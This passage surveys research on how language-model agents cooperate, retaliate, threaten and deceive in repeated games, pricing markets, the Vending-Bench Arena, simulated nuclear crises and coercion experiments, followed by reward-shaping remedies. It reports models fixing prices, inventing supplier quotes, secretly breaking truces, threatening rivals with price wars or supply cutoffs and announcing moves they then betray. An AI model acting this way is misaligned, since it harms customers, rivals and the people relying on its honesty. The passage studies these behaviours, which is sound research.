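The first four models clearly answer defection with defection, while the two GPT-5 models mostly defect whatever the opponent does. Affonso also describes Claude Opus 4.6 as close to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders whose play is consistent with grim trigger, but these two rates cannot distinguish the two strategies. Strict tit-for-tat and grim trigger players both never cooperate in the round after an opponent defects, so a rate near zero fits either strategy. The strategies differ in whether the player resumes cooperation after the opponent has resumed it.

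Models from the same developer also changed greatly between generations. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4% of rounds, so the decline does not extend to all of OpenAI's newer models. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated in about 70% of rounds and its two smaller ones in about 40%, but differences in their opponents may explain part of this gap. The nine frontier models in the study played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per pairing, whereas the sixteen others also played one another. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more if its opponents do. Because generations differed so much, these figures may not hold for models released since.

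### Putting a name to the strategy

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tried to identify models' strategies automatically. They generated games played by four strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift) and trained classifiers to tell them apart. The best classifier, a recurrent neural network, was about 94% accurate even when 5% of moves were random errors. They applied it to ten-round games between language models and kept only classifications with confidence above 90%.

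Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common label was always cooperate (31.7%), and Mistral Large's was tit-for-tat (29.9%).

These labels are weak evidence about retaliation. The classifier had to choose among four strategies, which did not include grim trigger, the strategy GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resembled most. Several of the four also make identical moves when nobody defects, and Huynh and colleagues counted an agent under every strategy that fitted. A model could therefore have a large share for win-stay, lose-shift without ever punishing anyone. Their standard set-up also gives each agent a cooperative or selfish personality, so some of the play may just reflect instructions. In their conclusion, they describe Llama as frequently using the always-defect strategy, which contradicts the shares they report.

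A forced-deviation test, like the one Kasberger and colleagues used on Q-learners, would distinguish most of these strategies. Akata and colleagues ran a simple version by having GPT-4 play a program that defects once. Those ten rounds reveal more about GPT-4 than many games without a defection could.

### Stakes, language and the last round

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number leaves its incentives unchanged. Huynh and colleagues multiplied the payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma by 0.1 and by 10. GPT-4o defected more when the payoffs were small, while Mistral Large did so when they were multiplied by 10. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern. At least two of the models were therefore reacting to something other than the game's incentives.

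The language of the prompt may also matter, but the evidence is inconsistent. The main text of the paper reports that the always-defect strategy was most common with Arabic prompts, followed by Vietnamese, but the appendix reports that it was most common with English prompts and that Vietnamese prompts produced the most unconditional cooperation. In a separate game in which three agents could contribute to a shared pool, some models cooperated more in English than in Vietnamese, by up to 29 percentage points.

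A defection in a known final round need not be retaliation, because nobody can punish it. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of games in each of the first nine rounds and in none in the tenth. Its earlier cooperation seems to have depended on having more rounds to play. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly 100% of games at the start and still did so in 57% of final rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments. Its decline may reflect retaliation against opponents that had defected earlier. Akata and colleagues reported that GPT-4 did not adjust its play in the last round.

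### Memory or reasoning

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their models reasoned about the game rather than reciting a famous strategy. Published tournament results could not have shown what would succeed against these particular opponents at these odds. The models also wrote an explanation for each move. In a sample of about 3,200 explanations, about 94% of those from the Gemini models and about 76% of those from the OpenAI models mentioned how long the match might last.

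This makes it unlikely that the models were replaying remembered games, but they may still have used knowledge from human text. Textbooks explain that cooperation is harder to sustain when a game is likely to end soon, and a model that has learned this can apply it to new odds of ending. The prompt made the game easy to connect to that knowledge because it stated the goal of maximising the total score, used the letters C and D for the moves and gave the familiar payoffs. The other studies used neutral letters, which removes one clue, but the payoffs are still recognisable.

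The models' explanations are also not reliable evidence of how they chose their moves. In the tournament with the shortest matches, GPT-4o mini wrote that the game had a 75% chance of ending, but still cooperated on the grounds that this could build trust. That looks more like a general tendency to cooperate than a calculation.

Payne and Alloui-Cros gave Gemini and GPT-4o mini identical prompts, so the differences in how they played must come mostly from how their developers built and trained them. Affonso suggests that training on text gives models a similar grasp of strategy, and that each developer's later training determines how cooperative they are. This is plausible, but comparing the developers' models cannot establish it, because the models differ in many other ways.

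### Announcements and exploited partners

Agents can also fail to retaliate when retaliation would help. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six five-player games. They ran 20 ten-round trials in each of 126 conditions. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move. It then saw everyone's moves and rated how much it trusted the other agents.

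How often agents deviated from what they had announced depended heavily on the game. Among groups of identical models, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude in one game to 98.6% for Llama in another. Where the rate was highest, agents had already described the deviation in their private plans in more than 90% of cases. But the prompt had separate questions for what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues also caution that the written plan may not reflect the computation behind the move.

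An agent can break an announcement without harming the others. In one game, five diners split a bill, and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Each diner's payoff is 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one, but a diner always gains by ordering the expensive meal. Groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements in this game, mostly by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one.

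Outcomes were more harmful in mixed groups. A single Llama agent that announced first earned an average of 0.82 among four GPT agents, which earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. The game's payoffs match these figures almost exactly if the other four always ordered expensively and Llama ordered cheaply in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. Each cheap order reduced Llama's own payoff by 3.8. If it had always ordered expensively, all five agents would have earned 2. It did not consistently switch, and the gap lasted through all ten rounds. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating the others' announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude felt free to ignore announcements. An agent that ignores announcements would presumably be hard to deter with an announced threat.

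Claude Opus 4.6 reciprocated cooperation in Affonso's games, but in Shi and colleagues' study it always ordered the expensive meal when playing with GPT-5.2. The instruction to maximise their own outcome, which Shi and colleagues gave their agents, may have contributed. The number of players also matters, because withdrawing cooperation in a group of five punishes everyone, not just the defector. A model's retaliation in a two-player game is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in a group.

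### Price wars in plans and in prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in essentially the same market that Calvano and colleagues used for Q-learning. Each agent received up to 100 periods of past prices, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote plans and insights for its next turn. The researchers did not tell the agents the demand formula or that their competitor was a program. They instructed the agents to seek high long-run profit, without mentioning retaliation or price wars.

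Prices rose above the competitive level in runs of only 300 periods, whereas the Q-learners had needed hundreds of thousands. The much newer GPT-5.2 also set high prices.

Small changes in the prompt had a large effect on prices. One version told the agent to explore strategies but "not take actions which undermine profitability." Another encouraged riskier exploration and said that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. In 21 runs with each version, agents given the first prompt set substantially higher prices and earned close to monopoly profits. When the researchers asked them, these agents also answered correctly that undercutting increases sales, so the extra information in the second prompt does not explain the difference.

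The plans suggest that avoiding price wars was one reason for the high prices. Only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences mentioned price wars, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and most of the 221 came from agents with the first prompt. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early points in the finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its insights and let it choose again. Across 3,024 trials, this raised the price by an average of 0.039 in the units of the original market. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038, so removing the earlier plans and insights cannot explain both effects.

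This is good causal evidence that concern about price wars raises prices. The effect was modest, less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. It was larger for agents with the second prompt (0.058) than the first (0.020), perhaps because the first prompt already made agents cautious.

There is much less evidence that the agents would have started a price war. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price followed its competitor's previous price. When the competitor's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's next price was about 0.010 lower with the first prompt and 0.002 lower with the second. They describe this as consistent with reward and punishment, and the reaction did last longer with the first prompt. But these reactions were much smaller than those of the Q-learners studied by Calvano and colleagues, which answered a price cut of 0.20 with a cut of 0.24.

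A reaction as small as GPT-4's would not deter undercutting. Suppose both firms charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.60 for a single period. It gains about 0.037 by the demand formula. It then loses only about 0.02 in total if its competitor reacts as the first-prompt estimate implies. The agents may react more strongly to a sudden large cut, and an average over ordinary play might not show this. They may also have kept prices high because they feared price wars that their competitors would never have started.

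The agents were not instructed to fear price wars and had no training in this market. Fish and colleagues do not identify what in GPT-4's training produced the caution. They suggest that published material on antitrust, including papers like their own, could strengthen the tendency in later models as developers add it to the training data.

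## Threats by language-model agents in business, crisis and negotiation simulations

The GPT-4 pricing agents could communicate only through their prices, so an agent had to guess whether its competitor would start a price war. Agents that can write to each other can explicitly threaten one. A written threat is easier to recognise than a pattern in a table of Q-values, but a language model can make threats it will never carry out. Experimenters therefore need to record both what an agent announces and what it does afterwards.

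What prompted the threat also matters. A threat is spontaneous if nothing in the task calls for it. Some tasks invite threats, for example by rewarding an agent for its rivals' losses, or by asking it every turn how it will respond if the other side misbehaves. In other experiments, the prompt includes instructions to coerce. A threat made under such instructions shows that a model can threaten, but it is weak evidence that the model would choose to.

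### Rival vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, built *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The model starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its location, searches the internet for wholesalers and negotiates with them by email. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to the prompt, only the model's bank balance at the end of the year counts.

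In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Each agent is told to maximise its profits relative to its competitors' and warned that only the most profitable agents will keep operating after a year, while the rest "will be shut down." Anthropic reprinted these instructions in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing that model's abilities and risks.

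Agents that aim to finish ahead of their rivals can credibly make threats that other agents can't. Suppose a price war would cost an agent $500 and its only rival $800. If the agent cares only about its own balance, it would rather avoid the war, so the rival has reason to doubt a threat to start one. If it cares about the difference between the two balances, the war would improve its position by $300, and the rival has good reason to believe the threat. The same goal also makes truces harder to sustain, since secretly undercutting a partner raises the agent's own profit and lowers the partner's.

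Agents can complain about one another to the simulated company's management, but management does not act on the complaints. In a round that Andon Labs ran in July 2026, the only reply to any complaint was an automatic message saying the complaint "may or may not be acted upon," according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Only the other agents could punish an agent that broke an agreement, by cutting their prices or refusing to trade.

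Price-fixing and deception don't involve a threat unless the agent also warns of consequences for refusing, although accounts of the Arena tend to group all three under one heading, such as misconduct. Two agents that agree to keep prices high harm their customers, but neither has to threaten the other. An agent that invents a rival quote to get a discount is deceiving its supplier. However, price-fixing often leads to threats, because cartel members need some way to stop one another from undercutting.

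### Cartels and their enforcement

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel and told one competitor about its arrangement with GPT-5.2. It also got a supplier to lower its prices, then pressed for further cuts by citing cheaper quotes that did not exist. This is price-fixing and deception rather than a threat, though a competitor might feel some pressure to join a cartel that already has members.

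An early version of Mythos Preview, which Andon Labs ran against Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, made the clearest use of leverage over a rival. According to Anthropic, it turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. Neither of the other models did this. Andon Labs later attributed supply leverage to Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview as a group, so Anthropic's account is more precise. Andon Labs did not test the final version of Mythos Preview.

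A wholesaler is normally free to stop selling, so whether this was a threat depends on the baseline, as in Nozick's example of the slave owner. Compared with a market in which the two had never traded, continued supply is a benefit the model could choose to offer. But the competitor had come to rely on those supplies, and losing them would leave it worse off. The demand also concerned the prices the competitor charged its own customers, which have nothing to do with the terms of a wholesale deal, so it is hard to see the proposal as ordinary bargaining.

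Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than its predecessors. Andon Labs found none of the deception or power-seeking seen in its predecessors, but the model frequently threatened other agents with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. It told one agent that "Jordan and I have far deeper reserves; Eastport would bleed out first," and asked it to restore its prices.

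This is an explicit trigger strategy. It is retaliation, because it responds to a breach of an agreement, but Eastport could avoid the harm only by giving up prices that it was entitled to charge, and customers would pay more if it complied. Opus 4.8 also may not have carried out its threat of a price war. Andon Labs reports that in the Arena the model priced a Coke well above its competitors' prices and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped.

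In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the rules did not forbid price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. When it turned down unethical actions, it usually cited the risk of punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. Stated reasons are unreliable, but if these are even roughly right, Opus 4.8 would have much less reason to hold back if management never punished misconduct.

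Claude Fable 5 followed in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it was the only model to propose fixing prices in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies, much as the early Mythos Preview had done. The evidence for this plan is a passage of private reasoning, and the leverage would become a threat only if the competitor learned of it.

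Andon Labs ran more business simulations to get more reliable numbers. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Two models with the same tendency to form cartels would differ by at least this much about 10% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high. Despite its collusion, Fable 5 came last in the Arena.

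Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes six games that Andon Labs ran in July with Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The agents wrote to each other under pseudonyms. Opus 5 went furthest, proposing or joining a cartel in every game. It once recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but it later proposed that the agents set minimum prices or divide the products among themselves.

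Miranda (2026), in *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir*, reports that Opus 5 used both threats and bribes to maintain these agreements. As a wholesaler, it offered competitors bulk discounts if they kept to set retail prices. Such a condition is an offer if buyers normally pay full price, but a threat to withdraw the discount if they have come to count on it. Sol refused the terms and repeatedly complained to management, without effect. Sol also acted in bad faith once, suggesting a minimum price and soon selling below it.

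Across the six games, Opus 5 broke eleven truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. It promised Kimi a truce for the whole year, broke it after 12 days without telling Kimi, and admitted this a week later. In another game, it emailed a proposal to end the price war while planning further cuts on its most profitable products. Such deception also weakens any threat the agent makes, because a target has reason to comply only if complying prevents the harm. A competitor that expects Opus 5 to undercut it anyway gains nothing by keeping its prices up.

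There is little evidence that this behavior was profitable. Sol won the round even though it refunded customers $655, compared with $8.54 for Opus 5. The $11,182 that several press reports describe as Opus 5's record result in this competition is its average from solo runs, in which it had no competitors to threaten or betray.

The pattern changed in September with Opus 5.5. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model considered and rejected collusion about thirty times in its runs and never took part in it. This removed the main reason Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had made threats, which was to enforce cartels. But Opus 5.5 still deceived its suppliers. In one run, it told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 79% of the prices it had really paid.

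The improvement is hard to attribute. Anthropic had changed the model, but Andon Labs had also changed the opponents, and GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either. In only four games, Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094, well behind GPT-6 Sol's $10,530 and slightly ahead of Grok's $7,930. It also earned less than Opus 5 when playing alone, but refusing to collude cannot explain that difference, because solo games have no other players.

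### What the Arena's goal explains

Nobody told these models to threaten anyone, but they had an incentive to, because they had to beat their competitors or face shutdown, and no authority would stop them. Still, the goal did not make cartels or threats inevitable. Andon Labs had seen GPT-5.5 join cartels in an earlier test, but it accepted no cartel offers in the five games against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. All three models had the same goal in those games, so their different choices probably reflect how the developers trained them, or the text they trained on.

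Andon Labs leans towards training as the explanation for Opus 4.6's behaviour. Claude World quotes it as saying that this behaviour raises safety questions now that developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train models to achieve goals, not only to be helpful assistants. If that training rewarded results in competitive tasks, models might have learned that pressuring others works. But they could also have imitated the cartels and price wars described in human text, and running the finished models cannot distinguish between these explanations.

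The models also often recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later proposed it under another name in the same run. So the Arena is better evidence of how these models behave in a competitive game than of how they would run a real shop.

A sentence in the prompt can greatly change how models behave. TechRepublic describes a separate test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which AI models manage other AI models. A clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation in every model tested. The Arena's prompt gives models a strong reason to press competitors hard, and the part that Anthropic reprinted sets no limit on how they may do it.

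### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, who had run the evolutionary tournaments with Alloui-Cros, also studied threats with far higher stakes than a price war. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a territorial crisis. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

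In every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then signaled its intentions and chose an action from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's signal only in the following turn. Payne gave the options hidden scores from −95 to 1,000 and counted an action as matching the signal if their scores were within 50 points.

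Payne also counted 285 conditional threats, meaning explicit statements of the form "if you do this, I will do that". GPT-5.2 made 241, Claude 34, and Gemini the remaining ten. The last column below shows each model's count divided by the approximate number of decisions it made.

| Model | Action matched signal | Action more aggressive | Action less aggressive | Conditional threats | Threats per 100 decisions |
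|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 241 | about 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 34 | about 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 10 | about 6 |

The simulation's design encouraged these threats. Every turn, each model had to give a "conditional signal" expressing its state's resolve and judge whether its opponent followed through on conditional threats. In the scenarios, models were warned that their state would lose its allies or its government if it backed down. One of the two leaders also had a doctrine of threatening massive retaliation. But all three models answered the same questions, so the format does not explain why GPT-5.2 threatened much more often than the other two.

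The opponent de-escalated in the next turn after only 77 of the 285 threats (27%). Payne concludes that threats failed more often than they succeeded. That describes the outcomes accurately, but a threat's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Opponents may have de-escalated just as often, or less often, after turns with no threat. The comparison would be difficult to make for GPT-5.2, because a threat that appears in almost every turn gives an opponent very little information.

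It is harder to tell how often the models carried out their threats, because Payne's count covers the opponent's reaction and not the threatener's next move. Many of the threats may also have been too vague to check. In one game, GPT-5.2 warned that if its opponent advanced further or used nuclear weapons, it would "respond with appropriate measures", which almost any later action would satisfy. In the same turn, Claude chose a limited nuclear strike, while GPT-5.2 stopped at nuclear signalling. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 consistently failed to back its threats with comparable action and that its opponents learned to discount them.

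One option at the top of the ladder was to target the other side's major cities and demand surrender. Claude reached this level in 64% of its games and never launched the attack. GPT-5.2 reached it in 36% and Gemini in 29%. All-out war occurred three times in the tournament. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a rule that simulated accidents turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model ever surrendered or made even a symbolic concession, so opponents defied every one of these demands, and the models that made them almost never carried out the threat.

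Claude nonetheless won 67% of its games, more than either rival, and the simulation's rules help explain why. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' scores. Once either side had used a nuclear weapon, a threat against cities counted at its full score of 850, compared with 1,000 for destroying them. A threat could therefore win nearly as much territory as the attack itself, whether or not the opponent treated it as credible, so Claude's wins are poor evidence that its threats persuaded its opponents.

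Claude's signals were also misleading, though this had little to do with threats. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500 on the escalation scale, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced, and above 500, 60% were. Payne regards this as a cunning strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. The strategy may have won territory, but an unannounced attack cannot deter an opponent, who learns of it too late to avoid it.

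GPT-5.2 acted much more aggressively in games with a deadline. Without one, it lost all four games it played against the other models, and its average action scored 78, roughly a conventional assault. With a deadline, it won six of eight and its average rose to 200. Opponents rated its resolve as highly credible in 67% of assessments, up from 43%. The deadline games also used different scenarios, some of which described an imminent attack or the fall of the government, so time pressure may not be the whole cause. Whatever the cause, tests under calm conditions would have given a false picture of how this model behaves in a crisis.

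A model can make a threat that has no strategic use. In the last turn of a fifteen-turn game, Gemini warned that it would launch a full nuclear strike on its opponent's population centres unless all operations stopped. The opponent could not have seen this warning until the next turn, so the threat could not have influenced the game. Gemini may have been writing what a leader in its position would be expected to say rather than what would help it win.

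Payne thinks the models probably got their strategic abilities from human text, including the large literature on nuclear strategy. He modelled the two states on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, which made that literature easy to draw on. But he points out that identical briefings produced very different behaviour in the three models, so the briefing did not determine how much each model threatened. This result does not show whether any of them would have made nuclear threats in a task that did not ask for statements of resolve.

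### Agents under orders to coerce

In the third case, the agents had explicit orders. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared persuasion, deception and coercion between language-model agents. It defines coercion as threatening and imposing penalties to change the incentives attached to another agent's options. An AI agent may not suffer, but it depends on its tools and has a task to complete, so another agent can still penalize its choices. The researchers knew of no earlier study of coercion between AI agents, although models had blackmailed people in hypothetical scenarios.

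In one of their experiments, two agents acted as personal assistants and had up to twelve turns to agree on a meeting time for their users. In the baseline runs, the first agent was prompted to negotiate fairly. In the others, it was prompted to get its user's preferred slot by one specified method. When that method was coercion, the agent also received tools to disrupt the other agent's work or expose a named person to reputational and financial harm. The other agent saw the consequences in system alerts, so it had evidence that the first agent could carry out a threat.

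Such threats won the preferred slot in some negotiations, but others ended without any agreement, which largely cancelled the gains. Schelling might have predicted that the threats would work, since the threatener plainly had the means to act. Suppose, for example, that an agent gets 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for a compromise and 0 for no meeting. If fair negotiation always produces a compromise, the agent averages 0.5. If coercion produces the preferred slot half the time and no meeting the other half, the agent still averages 0.5, but the other user is worse off than with a compromise whether the coercion succeeds or fails.

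The negotiation is closer to the ultimatum game that Press and Dyson described than to the experiments in which naive learners gradually adjusted to whatever terms they faced. A language model can reject terms outright. It might do so because it calculates that refusing is worthwhile, runs out of turns, or has learned from people to dislike giving in to threats, and the outcome alone is not enough to determine the reason.

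Persuasion had the same problem as coercion, but deception did not. It raised the first agent's average score by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, or by 0.29 counting runs in which the agent ignored its instructions. An undetected false claim about a user's calendar gives the other side no reason to walk away. In the paper's separate experiments on automated oversight, deception was again the most effective method, and coercion had smaller and less consistent effects.

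Because the prompt named the method and supplied the tools, these results measure what the agents could achieve by coercion, not how readily they would turn to it. Later tests need to measure the two separately. Smith and colleagues found coercion harder to elicit than the other methods, even when the agents were told to use it. Since deception was also useful, an agent trained not to make threats may simply switch to lying if it still gains from getting its way. Opus 5.5 refused every cartel but continued to lie to its suppliers.

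## Changing rewards and training data

Designers can discourage threats and lies by removing what an agent gains from them. In reward shaping, they add a term to the reward the agent learns to maximise, such as a penalty for harming others or a share of what others earn. If a language model picked up the behaviour from human text, developers may have to change the training text instead.

### A share of the other player's payoff

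Suppose a designer wants two agents in the prisoner's dilemma to care about each other, and so rewards each with its own payoff plus w times the other's, where w is a weight the designer chooses. With the standard payoffs, each agent gets 3 + 3w if both cooperate and 1 + w if both defect. If only one defects, the defector still gets 5, because the other's payoff is 0, and the cooperator gets 5w.

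Defecting against a cooperator is the better choice if 5 > 3 + 3w, which means w < 2/3. Defecting against a defector is the better choice if 1 + w > 5w, which means w < 1/4. As w rises, agents therefore lose the incentive to defect against a defector well before they lose the incentive to defect against a cooperator.

| w | Defect on a cooperator | Both cooperate | Cooperate with a defector | Both defect | Resulting game |
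|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.6 | 1 | 1.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Chicken |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | Cooperating is always better |

At w = 0.5, an agent does better by defecting against a cooperator (5 instead of 4.5) and by cooperating with a defector (2.5 instead of 1.5). These are the incentives of Chicken. If one agent commits to defecting, its partner's best reply is to cooperate, so the committed agent gets 5. In the original payoffs, the committed agent also earns 5, but its partner earns 0, although the partner could have secured 1 by defecting.

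Moderate altruism can thus remove the wish to punish, leave the wish to exploit and make threats more useful. The punishment in grim trigger also stops being credible, because once both agents have switched to permanent defection, either would gain by cooperating again even if the other kept defecting. The unequal arrangement between Ann and Bob can also get worse. With the original payoffs, a patient Bob who always cooperates would tolerate Ann defecting in up to two-thirds of rounds, because beyond that he averages less than 1. At w = 0.5, he would tolerate it in every round.

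A weight below 1/4 is safer in this game because punishing a defector is still worthwhile and cooperation requires less patience. Repeating the grim-trigger calculation gives a minimum δ of (2 − 3w)/(4 − w), which falls from 0.5 at w = 0 to about 0.37 at w = 0.2.

These limits depend on the payoffs. Kasberger and colleagues used a version that pays 48 for mutual cooperation, 50 for defecting on a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for being cheated. There the order reverses, and the incentive to exploit disappears at a w of about 0.06, while the incentive to defect on a defector disappears only at 0.52. With a weight of 0.5, agents could still defend themselves in that game but not in the standard one. A designer who does not know which games an agent will play cannot pick a weight that is safe in all of them.

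Removing rivalry from the reward may be a better first step than adding altruism. An agent rewarded for its lead over a single competitor, much like the agents in Vending-Bench Arena, gives its rival's profit a weight w of −1. The price war in the earlier example costs the agent $500 and its rival $800. This changes the agent's reward by −500 − 800w, so the war raises its reward only if w is below −0.625. At w = 0, the agent could still respond to a defection.

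### Envy and guilt

DeepMind researchers tried a more elaborate version of this idea in 2018. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed to explain why people care about fairness. In a group of N players, player i receives

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N−1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N−1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

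where rᵢ is the player's own payoff and the sums run over the other players j. The α term acts like envy, since it lowers the reward of a player who falls behind. The β term acts like guilt and lowers the reward of a player who gets ahead. In a game that unfolds over time, agents earn their rewards at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

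Groups of five agents learned to play two grid games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples remain, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In both games, an agent could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

Guilt worked in Cleanup. In groups where all five agents had the guilt term, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and no agent needed to spend reward on fining others. But groups needed many guilty agents to succeed, and Hughes and colleagues call these agents "quite exploitable". In Harvest, a single envious agent was enough to improve the group's behavior. It fined the agents that took too many apples, and they learned to take fewer, though the group lost a huge amount of reward to fines.

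An envious agent learns to fine others because this reduces its own penalty for being behind. With α = 5, the setting that gave the best results, an agent in a group of five loses 1.25 points of reward for every point by which another agent is ahead. If one rival is ahead by 10, the agent loses 12.5 points, but it can remove the whole gap by giving up 1 point to fine that rival. The designers built in both the fines and the envy, and the agents learned when to use the fines.

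Envy also has little to do with what the target has done. In a separate two-player game, one player started with twice as many apples, and the other could press a button that removed any the richer player had not yet collected. Ordinary agents never pressed it because they gained nothing from it, but envious agents did. This was spite rather than retaliation, since the richer player had done nothing to provoke it. A threat from an envious agent to press the button would also be credible, so envy is a poor way to get agents that punish defectors but cannot extort.

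### Moral rewards for a language model

A reward can also depend on what the other player did. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma 2, the small language model that learned to exploit its partners in the ShapeLLM experiments, with reinforcement learning. It played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat or against another language model, under one of four rewards:

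| Reward | What the agent received each round |
|---|---|
| Game | Its own payoff |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting on a partner that cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | Its own payoff plus its partner's |
| Combined | Its own payoff, minus 3 for defecting on a partner that cooperated in the previous round |

The utilitarian reward is the case w = 1, and the agent trained on it learned to always cooperate, as the derivation above predicts. The deontological reward penalizes an agent for betraying a cooperator but neither rewards nor penalizes what it does to a defector, so retaliation is allowed but not encouraged.

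The combined reward is the most interesting one for designers who want to keep retaliation. With the standard payoffs, an agent that considers only the current round does best by playing tit-for-tat. If its partner has just cooperated, defecting earns it 2 or −2, depending on the partner's next move, while cooperating earns 3 or 0. If its partner has just defected, the penalty doesn't apply, and defecting earns 5 or 1. An agent that also values future rewards might still prefer to forgive.

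Tennant and colleagues also trained the model on the game reward and then switched to a moral one. After the switch, the model unlearned part of its selfish strategy. Some of what it learned under the moral rewards carried over to four other games, including the stag hunt and Chicken. But the training did not carry over properly when the researchers swapped the words that stood for the two moves, which suggests that the model had partly learned to choose a particular word instead of a kind of action.

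*MoralReason* (2025) raises the related objection that the training and test games are too alike, and the training too long, to show that the model learned a general principle. This criticism is fair, because an agent could do well in all five games without being able to recognise a betrayal in a business negotiation, where nobody labels the moves.

Developers can also train on examples instead of rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate the calculated best choices of a selfish player and of a moral one, who gives some weight to what would happen if the other player acted the same way. The game was a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. With this method, the designer can see exactly how the model should answer a defection, but must choose the answers for every situation in advance.

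*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier findings that ethical constraints encourage cooperation but can also make models easier for self-interested agents to exploit. The utilitarian agent is the clearest case. It has no reason to stop cooperating with a partner that always defects, since the pair earns 5 in total if it cooperates and 2 if it defects.

### Blackmail in a single encounter

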